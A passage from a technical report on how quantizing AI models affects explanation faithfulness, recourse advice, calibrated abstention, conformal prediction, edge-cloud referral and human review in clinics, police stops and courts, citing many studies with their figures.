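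Singh and Roy propose storing explanations on nearby servers and reusing them for similar cases. Across three tests, one of which used vital signs from 200 patients, this cut the average wait from 127 milliseconds on the device to 42, and the servers answered 72% of requests from storage. However, the method requires a connection to the servers, and a stored explanation may come from someone else's case, which makes it a poor explanation of a patient's own.

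### Heat maps and feature weights after quantization

*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared explanations from five image models before and after quantization, using 1,250 photographs of pizza or steak and 1,000 of motorbikes or bicycles in Bangladesh. The table shows how closely each compressed model's explanations correlated with those of its original. A value of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no linear relationship.

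| Model | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

Rabbi and colleagues also compared the 20% of each image that the explanation ranked as most important. With LIME explanations and 8-bit compression, the original and compressed versions of DenseNet161 shared about 89% of that area. The two versions of EfficientNet-B0 shared about 25%, close to the 20% that two randomly chosen areas would share.

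Some of the apparent change in EfficientNet-B0's LIME result may be noise, because LIME hides patches at random and two runs on the same model can give different weights. Rabbi and colleagues don't report running LIME twice on each original, which would have measured this noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole change, because EfficientNet-B0 also came last under Grad-CAM, which involves no randomness.

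The study describes the loss of accuracy as marginal, but on one bicycle photograph EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 92% to 54% at 8 bits, close to an even split between two classes. A tester who recorded confidence as well as accuracy would have had some warning that the model had changed.

Rabbi and colleagues recommend DenseNet161 where explanations are critical, for example in health care, but it may be the wrong choice for a small device. The standard DenseNet161 has about 29 million weights and EfficientNet-B0 about 5 million, so EfficientNet-B0 at 16 bits needs less memory than DenseNet161 at 4 bits. If the smaller model is accurate enough, the supplier can leave it at 16 bits and avoid most of the problem of explanations changing at lower precision.

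An explanation that changes after compression can still be faithful to the compressed model. To test faithfulness, Rabbi and colleagues gradually blacked out each image, starting with the areas the explanation ranked highest, and recorded how the model's confidence fell. They also started with a blurred image and restored the areas in the same order. If the explanation is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second, so they measured the difference in average confidence between the two tests.

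In most cases, this gap changed little after quantization. For EfficientNet-B0's heat maps, it was 0.24 in the original model, 0.31 at 8 bits and 0.29 at 4 bits. The largest fall was in VGG19's LIME explanations, from 0.43 to 0.34 at 4 bits. Although the explanations had changed, they identified the areas that mattered to the compressed model about as well as the earlier explanations had for the original model.

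However, the test is not very demanding. A blurred bicycle still looks somewhat like a bicycle, unlike a black square, so even a random ranking of areas would probably produce a gap. Testers should include a random ranking for comparison. An explanation can also be stable without being very informative. DenseNet161's LIME explanations hardly changed, but their gap was only 0.11 in the original model, smaller than EfficientNet-B0's 0.16.

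A supplier should therefore compute explanations on the compressed model. If doctors checked that the original model's heat maps highlighted diseased tissue, they need to check the new maps too, because the earlier result may no longer apply.

On images that the original model classified correctly and the compressed model got wrong, the two models' heat maps usually disagreed. For the food photographs at 8 bits, average correlations between the maps ranged from −0.63 to −0.05, depending on the model. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the compressed model was relying on different parts of the picture. But Grad-CAM draws its map for one answer at a time, so if each map shows the evidence for its own model's answer, a map for "steak" should differ from a map for "pizza".

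It is uncertain how far these results carry over to medicine. A pizza fills much of the photograph, whereas an early sign of retinopathy may be a red dot a few pixels wide. The study also rounded only the weights, not the values passed between layers.

### Explanations that language models write

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of 4-bit and 8-bit quantization on six models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The models either wrote out their reasons or produced a counterfactual, a slightly edited text that should change the answer. Automatic measures of quality fell by up to 4.4%. Faithfulness fell by an average of 3.9% for written reasons and 1.5% for counterfactuals.

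Some models did far worse than these averages. In one test of faithfulness, researchers put examples in the prompt that pushed the model toward a particular answer. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not reflect that influence. The table gives the percentage of faithful explanations on questions about health claims.

| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits, simple rounding | 4 bits, GPTQ |
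|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 93.4 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 84.3 | 82.3 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 90.9 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 91.7 |

The 14-billion-weight Qwen model lost almost half its faithful explanations with one 4-bit method and none with the other. A second measure, which checks whether the same parts of the input influenced the answer and the explanation, improved for the version that lost almost half, so at least one of the two measures must be incomplete. The largest Llama model lost 10 points at 8 bits, so even 8 bits, the safer default, needs a check when a hospital intends to show patients the model's reasons.

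Wang and colleagues also asked 48 native English speakers to rate explanations for trustworthiness and coherence. Ratings for the quantized models were up to 8.5% lower. The explanations came from three Qwen models and concerned whether one everyday sentence follows from another, which raters could judge without expertise. The ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, but a convincing explanation can still be unfaithful. Such an explanation could do more harm in a clinic than a clumsy one, because people would be less likely to question it.

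When language models rated the same explanations, their scores did not correlate significantly with the human scores, so a supplier cannot assume that another AI will detect the decline.

### Advice that stops working

Recourse is advice about what a person could change to get a different decision. This advice can fail after the model is compressed, even when the decision about that person stays the same.

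Suppose a prison uses a model to recommend people for early release. The model adds 0.46 times the share of a treatment program completed, 0.33 times the share of job training completed and 0.19 times the share of meetings attended, and recommends release if the total is at least 0.5. A prisoner has completed half of the treatment and half of the training, and has attended 30% of the meetings. His score is 0.452, so the model doesn't recommend release. According to the explanation he gets from the software, completing 61% of the treatment would be enough, since that would raise his score to 0.503.

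The prison's tablet runs a 4-bit version, in which the weights are 0.400, 0.267 and 0.133, as in the toy model at the start of this report. It also refuses him today, so a test that counts flips finds nothing wrong. But when he reaches 61%, the tablet gives him 0.417 and refuses him again. He needed to complete 82%, three times as much extra treatment as he was told he needed.

Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, measured how often this happens. They used data on incomes, German borrowers and US defendants. The defendant data came from an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use. For each person, they found the smallest change that would get a favorable decision from the original model without altering fixed characteristics such as age, then tried the same change on a quantized model. The table shows the results in percent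 for models that used 4 bits throughout and for the researchers' own method, which gives some layers more bits than others.

| Data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 4 bits | Advice that fails, 4 bits | Extra effort needed, 4 bits | Advice that fails, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.8 | 85.6 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 6.1 |
| German credit | 77.2 | 77.0 | 14.1 | 19.1 | 5.2 |
| US defendants | 68.8 | 68.5 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 7.4 |

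For the defendants, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but more than one in six pieces of advice stopped working. The advice is this fragile because the smallest change that alters a decision takes a person just across the line between two decisions, where a small rounding error can push them back.

Yahyati and colleagues prove that if quantization changes the model's score for each possible decision by at most *ε*, the advice still works when the favorable decision was ahead of its closest rival by more than 2*ε*. At worst, the favorable decision loses *ε* and the rival gains *ε*. With a standard method that mixes different numbers of bits, 68% of the advice to defendants met this condition, and none of it failed. Of the advice that didn't meet it, 43% failed.

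The method trains the quantized model to classify the training cases correctly and to give the favorable decision at the points someone would reach by following the original model's advice. Without the second goal, failures on the income data doubled to 12.0%.

An organization can avoid most of these failures more simply by computing the advice on the compressed model. The advice then works when the person receives it, although following it may take more effort than following the original model's advice. To protect people if the software changes later, the organization can recommend a change that puts them well past the decision boundary, or promise to honor the advice it gave. Some of the failures may come from the quantized models' training rather than from rounding, as with the flips that Kamal and Talbert counted.

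Defendants cannot change their age or criminal record, and changing the other factors may alter their risk score without making a new offense any less likely.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks high-stakes decisions should not rely on explanations of this kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell whether their own case is one of those. Rudin prefers models that people can read directly, which she says are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful items, such as age or the number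 of previous arrests.

One of her examples is a rule list that a program called CORELS produced from data on defendants in Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
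4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. The cheapest processor can run it, or a clerk can apply it on paper, so it needs no compression. A 30-year-old defendant whose record wrongly shows four prior offenses instead of three can see that the mistake changed his result.

A readable rule can still be unfair. The first line counts against a 19-year-old man who has never been in trouble. But his lawyer can read it and object to the court's use of age and sex, which would be much harder if the same pattern were spread across thousands of weights.

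Hospitals have a similar tool for estimating the risk of seizures from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. The score, known as 2HELPS2B, gives one point for a previous seizure, one for each of four abnormal EEG features, and two for brief bursts of rhythmic activity. The published risks follow the formula

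risk = 1/(1 + *e*^(3 − points)),

so the risk is about 5% with no points, 12% with one, 27% with two, 50% with three and 95% with six. A doctor can memorize the points and work out the risk without a computer.

Images and speech rarely allow anything this simple, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, unlike the number of prior offenses. No short list of rules about pixels can recognize a damaged retina. Even the seizure score relies on a specialist, or another model, to find the patterns in the EEG. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that explain an answer by comparing parts of the picture with training examples. A person can look at the examples, but the network still calculates the similarity in layers that nobody can interpret.

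A device can often separate interpreting the data from making the decision. A neural network might count the hemorrhages in a retinal photograph, and a written rule would set how many warrant a referral. Compression could still make the network miscount, but a nurse or doctor could check the count against the picture. The data for reoffending scores are already a short table of facts, so a court has little reason to accept a model it cannot read.

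### Whether explanations help people notice errors

People tend to accept a machine's output even without an explanation, and giving them one does not reliably make them more careful. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A reasonably good AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with heat maps.

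The researchers also showed clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point benefit was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Some of the heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning, but most clinicians did not know that an AI could be biased in this way.

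A more precise explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw the suspicious area marked, while others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with the marked area and 85.3% with the similar images. When it was wrong, accuracy was only 23.6% with the marked area and 26.1% with the similar images.

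Readable models have the same weakness. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is compatible with Rudin's argument that a defendant should be able to read the rule, but a court cannot rely on a busy judge to spot a bad prediction just because the rule is on the screen.

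Explanations help more when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation let them quickly see whether the suggested route worked. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes.

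When the device draws a box around a suspected hemorrhage, a trained retinal grader can check that spot in seconds. A patch of color across half the retina is too broad to check that quickly. When the device reports no disease, it has nothing to box, so this kind of explanation does little to protect patients whose disease the device misses.

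## Making the device abstain and refer doubtful cases

A device can abstain from deciding a case and refer it to a person or a larger model. This helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Compression can change a model's confidence even when its answers stay the same, so a device that keeps the original model's confidence threshold may refer too few cases.

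### Choosing the threshold

For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest rule has two cut-offs. A retinal camera might flag a patient when the model gives a probability of disease above 80%, clear the patient when the probability is below 5%, and refer everyone in between to a trained grader. The cut-offs need not be symmetrical. A missed disease does more harm than an unnecessary appointment, so the clinic can require more confidence to clear a patient than to flag one.

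Widening the gap between the cut-offs leaves fewer errors but gives the graders more work. Suppose a model would get 400 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a clinic refers the 1,500 cases with the lowest confidence, which contain 60% of those errors. The clinic then compresses the model. The new version also makes 400 errors, but its confidence is inflated, so the old threshold refers only 800 cases, which contain 35% of the errors. At three minutes per review, the graders' work falls from 75 hours to 40, but the number of errors in cases that are not referred rises from 160 to 260.

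| | Cases referred | Cases decided | Errors left | Error rate | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0 | 10,000 | 400 | 4.0% | none |
| Original model | 1,500 | 8,500 | 160 | 1.9% | 75 hours |
| Compressed model, old threshold | 800 | 9,200 | 260 | 2.8% | 40 hours |

After compression, 100 more people get a wrong decision that nobody reviews. The clinic may not notice, because the only visible change is a shorter queue, which looks like an improvement. But if the clinic runs both models on the same 1,000 images, the original will refer about 150 and the compressed version about 80, a difference far too large to be chance.

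The table counts only the errors in cases the device decides, and the reviewers will make some of their own.

### What compression does to confidence

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tested 4-bit versions of eight language models on nine sets of questions. Calibration was worse than the original model's in 58–67% of the combinations of model and question set, depending on the quantization method. Confidence rose on some tasks and fell on others, so a supplier cannot correct for quantization by always raising the confidence threshold. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also narrowed, which makes any threshold less useful.

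One of their tests measured abstention directly by having models judge whether a passage contained the answer to a question. After a standard 4-bit quantization that used sample texts from Wikipedia, the models agreed with their originals only 74% of the time. Agreement rose to 85% when three quarters of the sample texts were questions on which the original model was nearly undecided. A supplier that relies on abstention should therefore include doubtful cases among the samples it uses for quantization. That mix did worse than several others on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the choice of samples depends on what the device will do.

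Engineers often repair confidence after compression with temperature scaling. The model gives each possible answer a score *s*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer *i* = *e*^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / (*e*^(*s*₁/*T*) + *e*^(*s*₂/*T*) + …).

Engineers fit the temperature *T*, a single number, on cases with known answers. With scores of 3 and 0, the model's confidence is 95% when *T* is 1 and 82% when *T* is 2. The answer with the highest score stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot undo a flip. It makes the displayed percentages more accurate, but for a yes-or-no decision it leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, so it separates right from wrong answers no better than moving the threshold would.

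If compression has reduced that separation, the device has to refer more cases to keep its error rate down. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 1,172 school science questions. They chose a new threshold for each model at each precision, aiming to keep errors below 10% of the questions answered. The table gives percentages.

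| Model | Answered, 16 bits | Answered, 8 bits | Answered, 4 bits | Errors among answers, 16 bits | Errors among answers, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 84.9 | 81.3 | 75.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.5 | 70.2 | 61.8 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 29.4 | 20.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.5 |

The new thresholds kept the average error rate under the limit everywhere. When Gemma was compressed to 4 bits, its accuracy on the full set of questions fell by less than 4 points, but the share of questions it could answer within the limit fell by four fifths. A clinic that bought such a device would have to review 94% of its cases by hand. Besides accuracy, a buyer should ask what share of cases the compressed model can decide within the error limit.

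Salem and colleagues tested whether a threshold still worked after they told Qwen3 to reason step by step. With the old threshold, the error rate was 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. They recommend choosing the threshold again whenever the precision changes, though they did not try the 16-bit threshold on the 4-bit models.

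### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a method for setting a cut-off so that a stated error limit holds on average, whatever model produced the scores. With 500 cases and a limit of 5%, it works like this:

1. Collect 500 cases with known answers that resemble the ones the device will see. None of them should have played a part in training or compressing the model.
2. Run the compressed model on them, on the device. For each case, record 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the correct answer got little probability.
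3. Sort the 500 scores and take the 476th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For each new patient, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A retinal photograph with a 70% probability of moderate disease, 25% of mild disease and 5% of no disease gets the list "moderate or mild". If moderate disease needs a specialist and mild disease does not, the device should abstain. It can decide alone when every answer on the list leads to the same action.

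*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives the formula for the cut-off's position, which is the number of cases plus one, multiplied by the share of lists that should be right and rounded up. With 500 old cases, 501 × 0.95 is 475.95, which rounds up to 476. If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 places in the sorted order. The chance that it is no higher than the 476th score is then at least 476/501, or just over 95%. Using the 475th score would give only 94.8%.

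The 5% limit applies to all the lists together, so a device that acts only on the short ones can have a higher error rate. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 lists contain a single answer and all 50 wrong lists are among them. The device would then be wrong in 8.3% of the cases it decides alone. For such a device, it is better to limit the error rate among the answered cases directly, as Salem and colleagues did. For each possible threshold, they counted the errors among the answers it let through, calculated the highest error rate compatible with that count at 95% confidence, and kept the loosest threshold for which that rate was within the limit.

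### What the guarantee leaves out

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees the error limit only on average over many people. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) distinguishes this from the stronger guarantee that the limit holds for every individual input. If 90% of a clinic's patients have light skin and get a wrong list 3% of the time, the other 10% can get one 23% of the time and the average is still 5%.

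A clinic can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but it then needs enough cases from each one. By the 3/*n* rule for error-free tests, an error limit of 10% requires about 30 answered cases from the group, and a limit of 2% about 150. Smaller calibration sets also lead to more referrals. With 50 calibration questions, Llama could answer 28% of the science questions within the limit. With 100 it could answer 56%, and with 500, 70%.

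A change in the mix of cases can also break a guarantee that holds only on average. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3's error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of the trials. Defining "hard" by Qwen3's own confidence exaggerated the problem, but the figure was still 31% when they used another model's scores. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty nearly eliminated the violations, mostly because the device abstained more. A single threshold strict enough to answer equally few questions protected the groups about as well. With more abstention, members of a group the model serves badly will wait for a person more often than everyone else.

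Even when conditions stay the same, the real error rate depends on which cases are in the calibration set. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that the rate varies more when the set is small. With 500 cases and a 5% error limit, the share of correct lists will usually be between 93% and 97%. With 50 cases, it can easily be as low as 89%.

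Calibrating on the wrong version of the model can do far more damage. Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight language models at three precisions and four temperatures. On a hard exam with up to ten possible answers per question, they aimed for lists that contained the right answer 90% of the time. For 4-bit models at a low temperature, the lists contained it 90.2% of the time when the cut-off came from the same settings. When the cut-off came from one of the other eleven combinations, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst combination for each model averaged 50.8%. Most of these combinations differed in temperature as well as precision, so quantization alone would probably lower the figure less. But an engineer who calibrates the original model on a server and then ships a compressed one with other default settings makes the same kind of change.

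The lists that met the coverage target contained six to eight answers on average, which is too vague to act on. A supplier can meet any such target by making the lists long, so a buyer should ask how often the list is short enough to base a decision on.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested a cautious method for devices whose settings may vary in the field. They calculated a cut-off for every setting and used the largest, which kept all eight models at about 90% or above. This method would suit a police force or clinic whose phones contain different chips, since the same 8-bit file can give different answers on different processors.

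### Passing hard cases to a larger model

A device can also refer doubtful cases to a larger model instead of a person. In *Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* (2026), a small model handles the clear cases on the device and a large one on a server handles the rest. The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The small model reached 0.842 alone and the large one 0.962. Sending 20.3% of cases to the server gave 0.941, more than four fifths of the improvement. The average delay was 103 milliseconds, with about 80% of cases taking 14 milliseconds and those sent to the server taking about 450.

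Hospitals can use the same design for text. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) recommends referring any answer with a probability below 0.94 to a stronger model. About 38% of answers fell below that threshold, and the combined system was right 98.2% of the time. The stronger model in this test ran in the cloud, so the referred text left the hospital. Where rules forbid that, the hospital needs a strong model on its own premises.

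The rule for combining the two models' answers can matter as much as their accuracy. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) tested a small model that flags eyes for referral and a server model that grades how severe the disease is. The small model flagged 295 of the 298 eyes that needed a specialist, and the other three never reached the server. Those three were the only misses when the server only graded the flagged eyes, but misses rose to 15 when it could also overrule the small model and clear an eye. The published rates imply that the first rule sends 68 healthy or mildly affected eyes to a specialist, out of 733 tested, and that the second would spare some of them. A clinic with enough appointments should choose the first rule, because it is better to examine 68 eyes unnecessarily than to miss 12 more that need treatment.

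Simple confidence thresholds do not always refer the right cases. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment*, tested small and large models on photographs, radio signals and questions about telecommunications. They wanted the small model to keep a case only if its list of possible answers was also likely enough to contain the right one according to the large model's probabilities. Ordinary thresholds missed this target on photographs and radio signals, where the small models were overconfident. They met it on the telecommunications questions, but sent far more cases to the large model than necessary.

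Their alternative uses a third, very simple model, trained on 200 cases, to predict which of the small model's lists are good. The software ranks new cases together with 500 for which the large model's answer is known. It then removes cases from the bottom of the ranking until the estimated share of bad lists among the rest is within the limit, and sends the removed cases to the server. The method met the target on all three tasks. The small models were separate networks, not quantized versions of the large ones, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for compressed models.

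*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) studies compression. Its software keeps a 4-bit model's decision only where that model would disagree with the 16-bit original at most 5% of the time, even on a cautious estimate. It can set a separate threshold for each possible answer, which would let a clinic refer "no disease" answers more readily than "disease" answers. The cases it refers are mostly close calls, with a median margin of 0.35 between the leading answers, compared with 5.12 for the cases it keeps.

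Both methods use the large model's answer as the standard. If both models make the same mistake about a patient, the case stays on the device and neither method counts an error.

### When referral fails

A confidence threshold will not refer errors that the model makes with high confidence. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* recommends also checking each answer against fixed rules that catch impossible combinations of answers. A device can also check the input before running the model and reject a blurred photograph or a noisy recording. Input checks matter especially after compression, because Nguyen and Hy warn that quantized models may be more sensitive to conditions that differ from those used for calibration.

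A device cannot refer doubtful cases to a larger model when its connection fails. Hanafy, Wu and colleagues, in *Failure-Resilient ML Inference at the Edge through Graceful Service Degradation*, propose keeping a smaller backup model nearby. In a simulation, ten small computers could hold full-size backups for up to 10 applications, or smaller backups for up to 17 with almost no loss of accuracy. They warn that lower accuracy can be life-threatening in some uses, such as self-driving cars. A backup model therefore needs its own threshold and tests, and should not decide anything without them. Hanafy and colleagues also suggest processing fewer video frames, in their example 10 a second instead of 24. For a street camera, this is safer than switching to a smaller model, because it could miss a wanted person but does not make a false match more likely.

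The third failure is that referrals arrive faster than staff can review them. Suppose the clinic in the example sees its 10,000 cases every month and has 60 hours for review. It can review 1,200 of the 1,500 referrals, so 300 are left over each month. After six months, 1,800 people are waiting and a new referral takes six weeks. The manager will be tempted to lower the confidence threshold until staff can review every referral, which leaves errors undetected, as in the last row of that table.

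*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends putting stronger models between the first model and the human reviewers, so that the reviewers see only the difficult or risky cases. If a larger model could safely settle 1,000 of the 1,500 referrals, the reviewers would need 25 hours for the other 500. A clinic without such a model should screen fewer people or hire more reviewers. Until it does, its reviewers should start with the patients whom a delay would harm most.

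### Safe defaults in a clinic, at a police stop and in court

The organization also has to decide what happens when the device abstains and nobody is available to take the case. Doing nothing can be unsafe, so the default has to depend on how much harm waiting would cause.

In a clinic, the device must never show "no result" in a way that could be mistaken for "no disease". If the device cannot grade a second photograph either, the nurse should store it for a specialist, as when the connection is lost, and give the patient a date for the result. If appointments are scarce, patients with an uncertain result should be seen after those the device clearly flagged but before those due for routine checks. If the device gives no result in an emergency, staff should treat the patient as they would without it. A midwife whose scanner cannot date a pregnancy should estimate the date from the woman's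 last period. If the woman is at risk of pre-eclampsia and may be close to 20 weeks, the midwife should ask a doctor about aspirin that day instead of waiting for a better scan.

At a police stop, the app should by default give no alert when a match is doubtful. The officer then knows no more about the person than before, and an unclear result does not justify holding them longer or searching them. But if someone in a medical emergency cannot give their name, the app might reasonably show a doubtful match so that the officer can look for a relative to call or a medical condition to mention to the ambulance crew. Medical staff should confirm the person's identity before relying on any record.

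In court, transcription software should mark a doubtful passage as unclear and link it to the recording, so that someone can listen before anyone quotes it. Filling the gap with the most likely words would hide the problem. If software cannot produce a risk score for a defendant, the judge should decide without one and should not treat the missing score as a sign of danger. The hearing should also take place as scheduled, since a defendant in custody would otherwise stay in jail because of a technical fault.

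## Designing human review that catches errors

A common safeguard against AI errors is to have a person check the device's output. The reviewer can correct the device's mistakes, but may also accept them or overrule the device when it is right. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often each happens.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a device makes 10,000 decisions and 200 of them are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones, which leaves 80. They also wrongly overrule 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, which adds 98 new errors. The total falls only from 200 to 178, so it takes about 450 reviews to reduce it by one error.

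In general,

errors after review = *E*(1 − *c*) + (*N* − *E*)*w*,

where *N* is the number of decisions, *E* is the number the device gets wrong, *c* is the share of these that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of correct decisions they wrongly overrule. Here, raising *c* by one percentage point removes 2 errors, while raising *w* by one point adds 98. When the device is rarely wrong, the rate of wrongful overrules therefore matters far more. With a catch rate of 60%, review stops helping once reviewers overrule just over 1.2% of the correct decisions.

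| Review | Errors caught | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overrules 1% | 120 | 98 | 178 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly overrules 1% | 160 | 98 | 138 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overrules 0.5% | 120 | 49 | 129 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overrules 2% | 120 | 196 | 276 |
| Same rates as the second row, but only for the 1,000 most doubtful cases | 72 | 9 | 137 |

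The last row assumes that the doubtful cases contain 120 of the 200 errors. Reviewing only those cases removes more errors than reviewing everything, with a tenth of the work, because reviewers have fewer chances to overturn a correct decision. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since cases that are hard for the device are often hard for people too.

The totals also give all errors equal weight. If the 120 errors caught were missed diseases and the 98 new ones were unnecessary referrals, the review would be much more useful than the small fall in total errors suggests.

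### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the gap in each group may exist because correct suggestions made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone.

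Doctors trained to question AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors given errors would have done better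 alone.

A mostly accurate assistant can still help overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

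The sources made doctors more likely to accept the AI's errors. When a doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Doctors who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

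Harm from wrong advice was much rarer in a randomized trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%, close to the error rate in the example above. Pathologists were less accurate with AI in 32 observations, including 12 where they adopted the model's error, but AI improved their accuracy more often than it reduced it. The trial is good evidence that specialists can work safely with an accurate model, but it does not show how less experienced staff would do.

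Experienced reviewers seem less likely to be misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. The study had only nine readers, and the mammography results show that experience does not fully protect against this bias. But a clinic that buys a device because it has no specialist will usually have an inexperienced reviewer.

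### Matching faces after the system's verdict

Police officers and border guards often have to decide whether a face recognition system has matched the right person. In three experiments reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces labelled on screen as the same person or different people. People were less accurate when the label was wrong.

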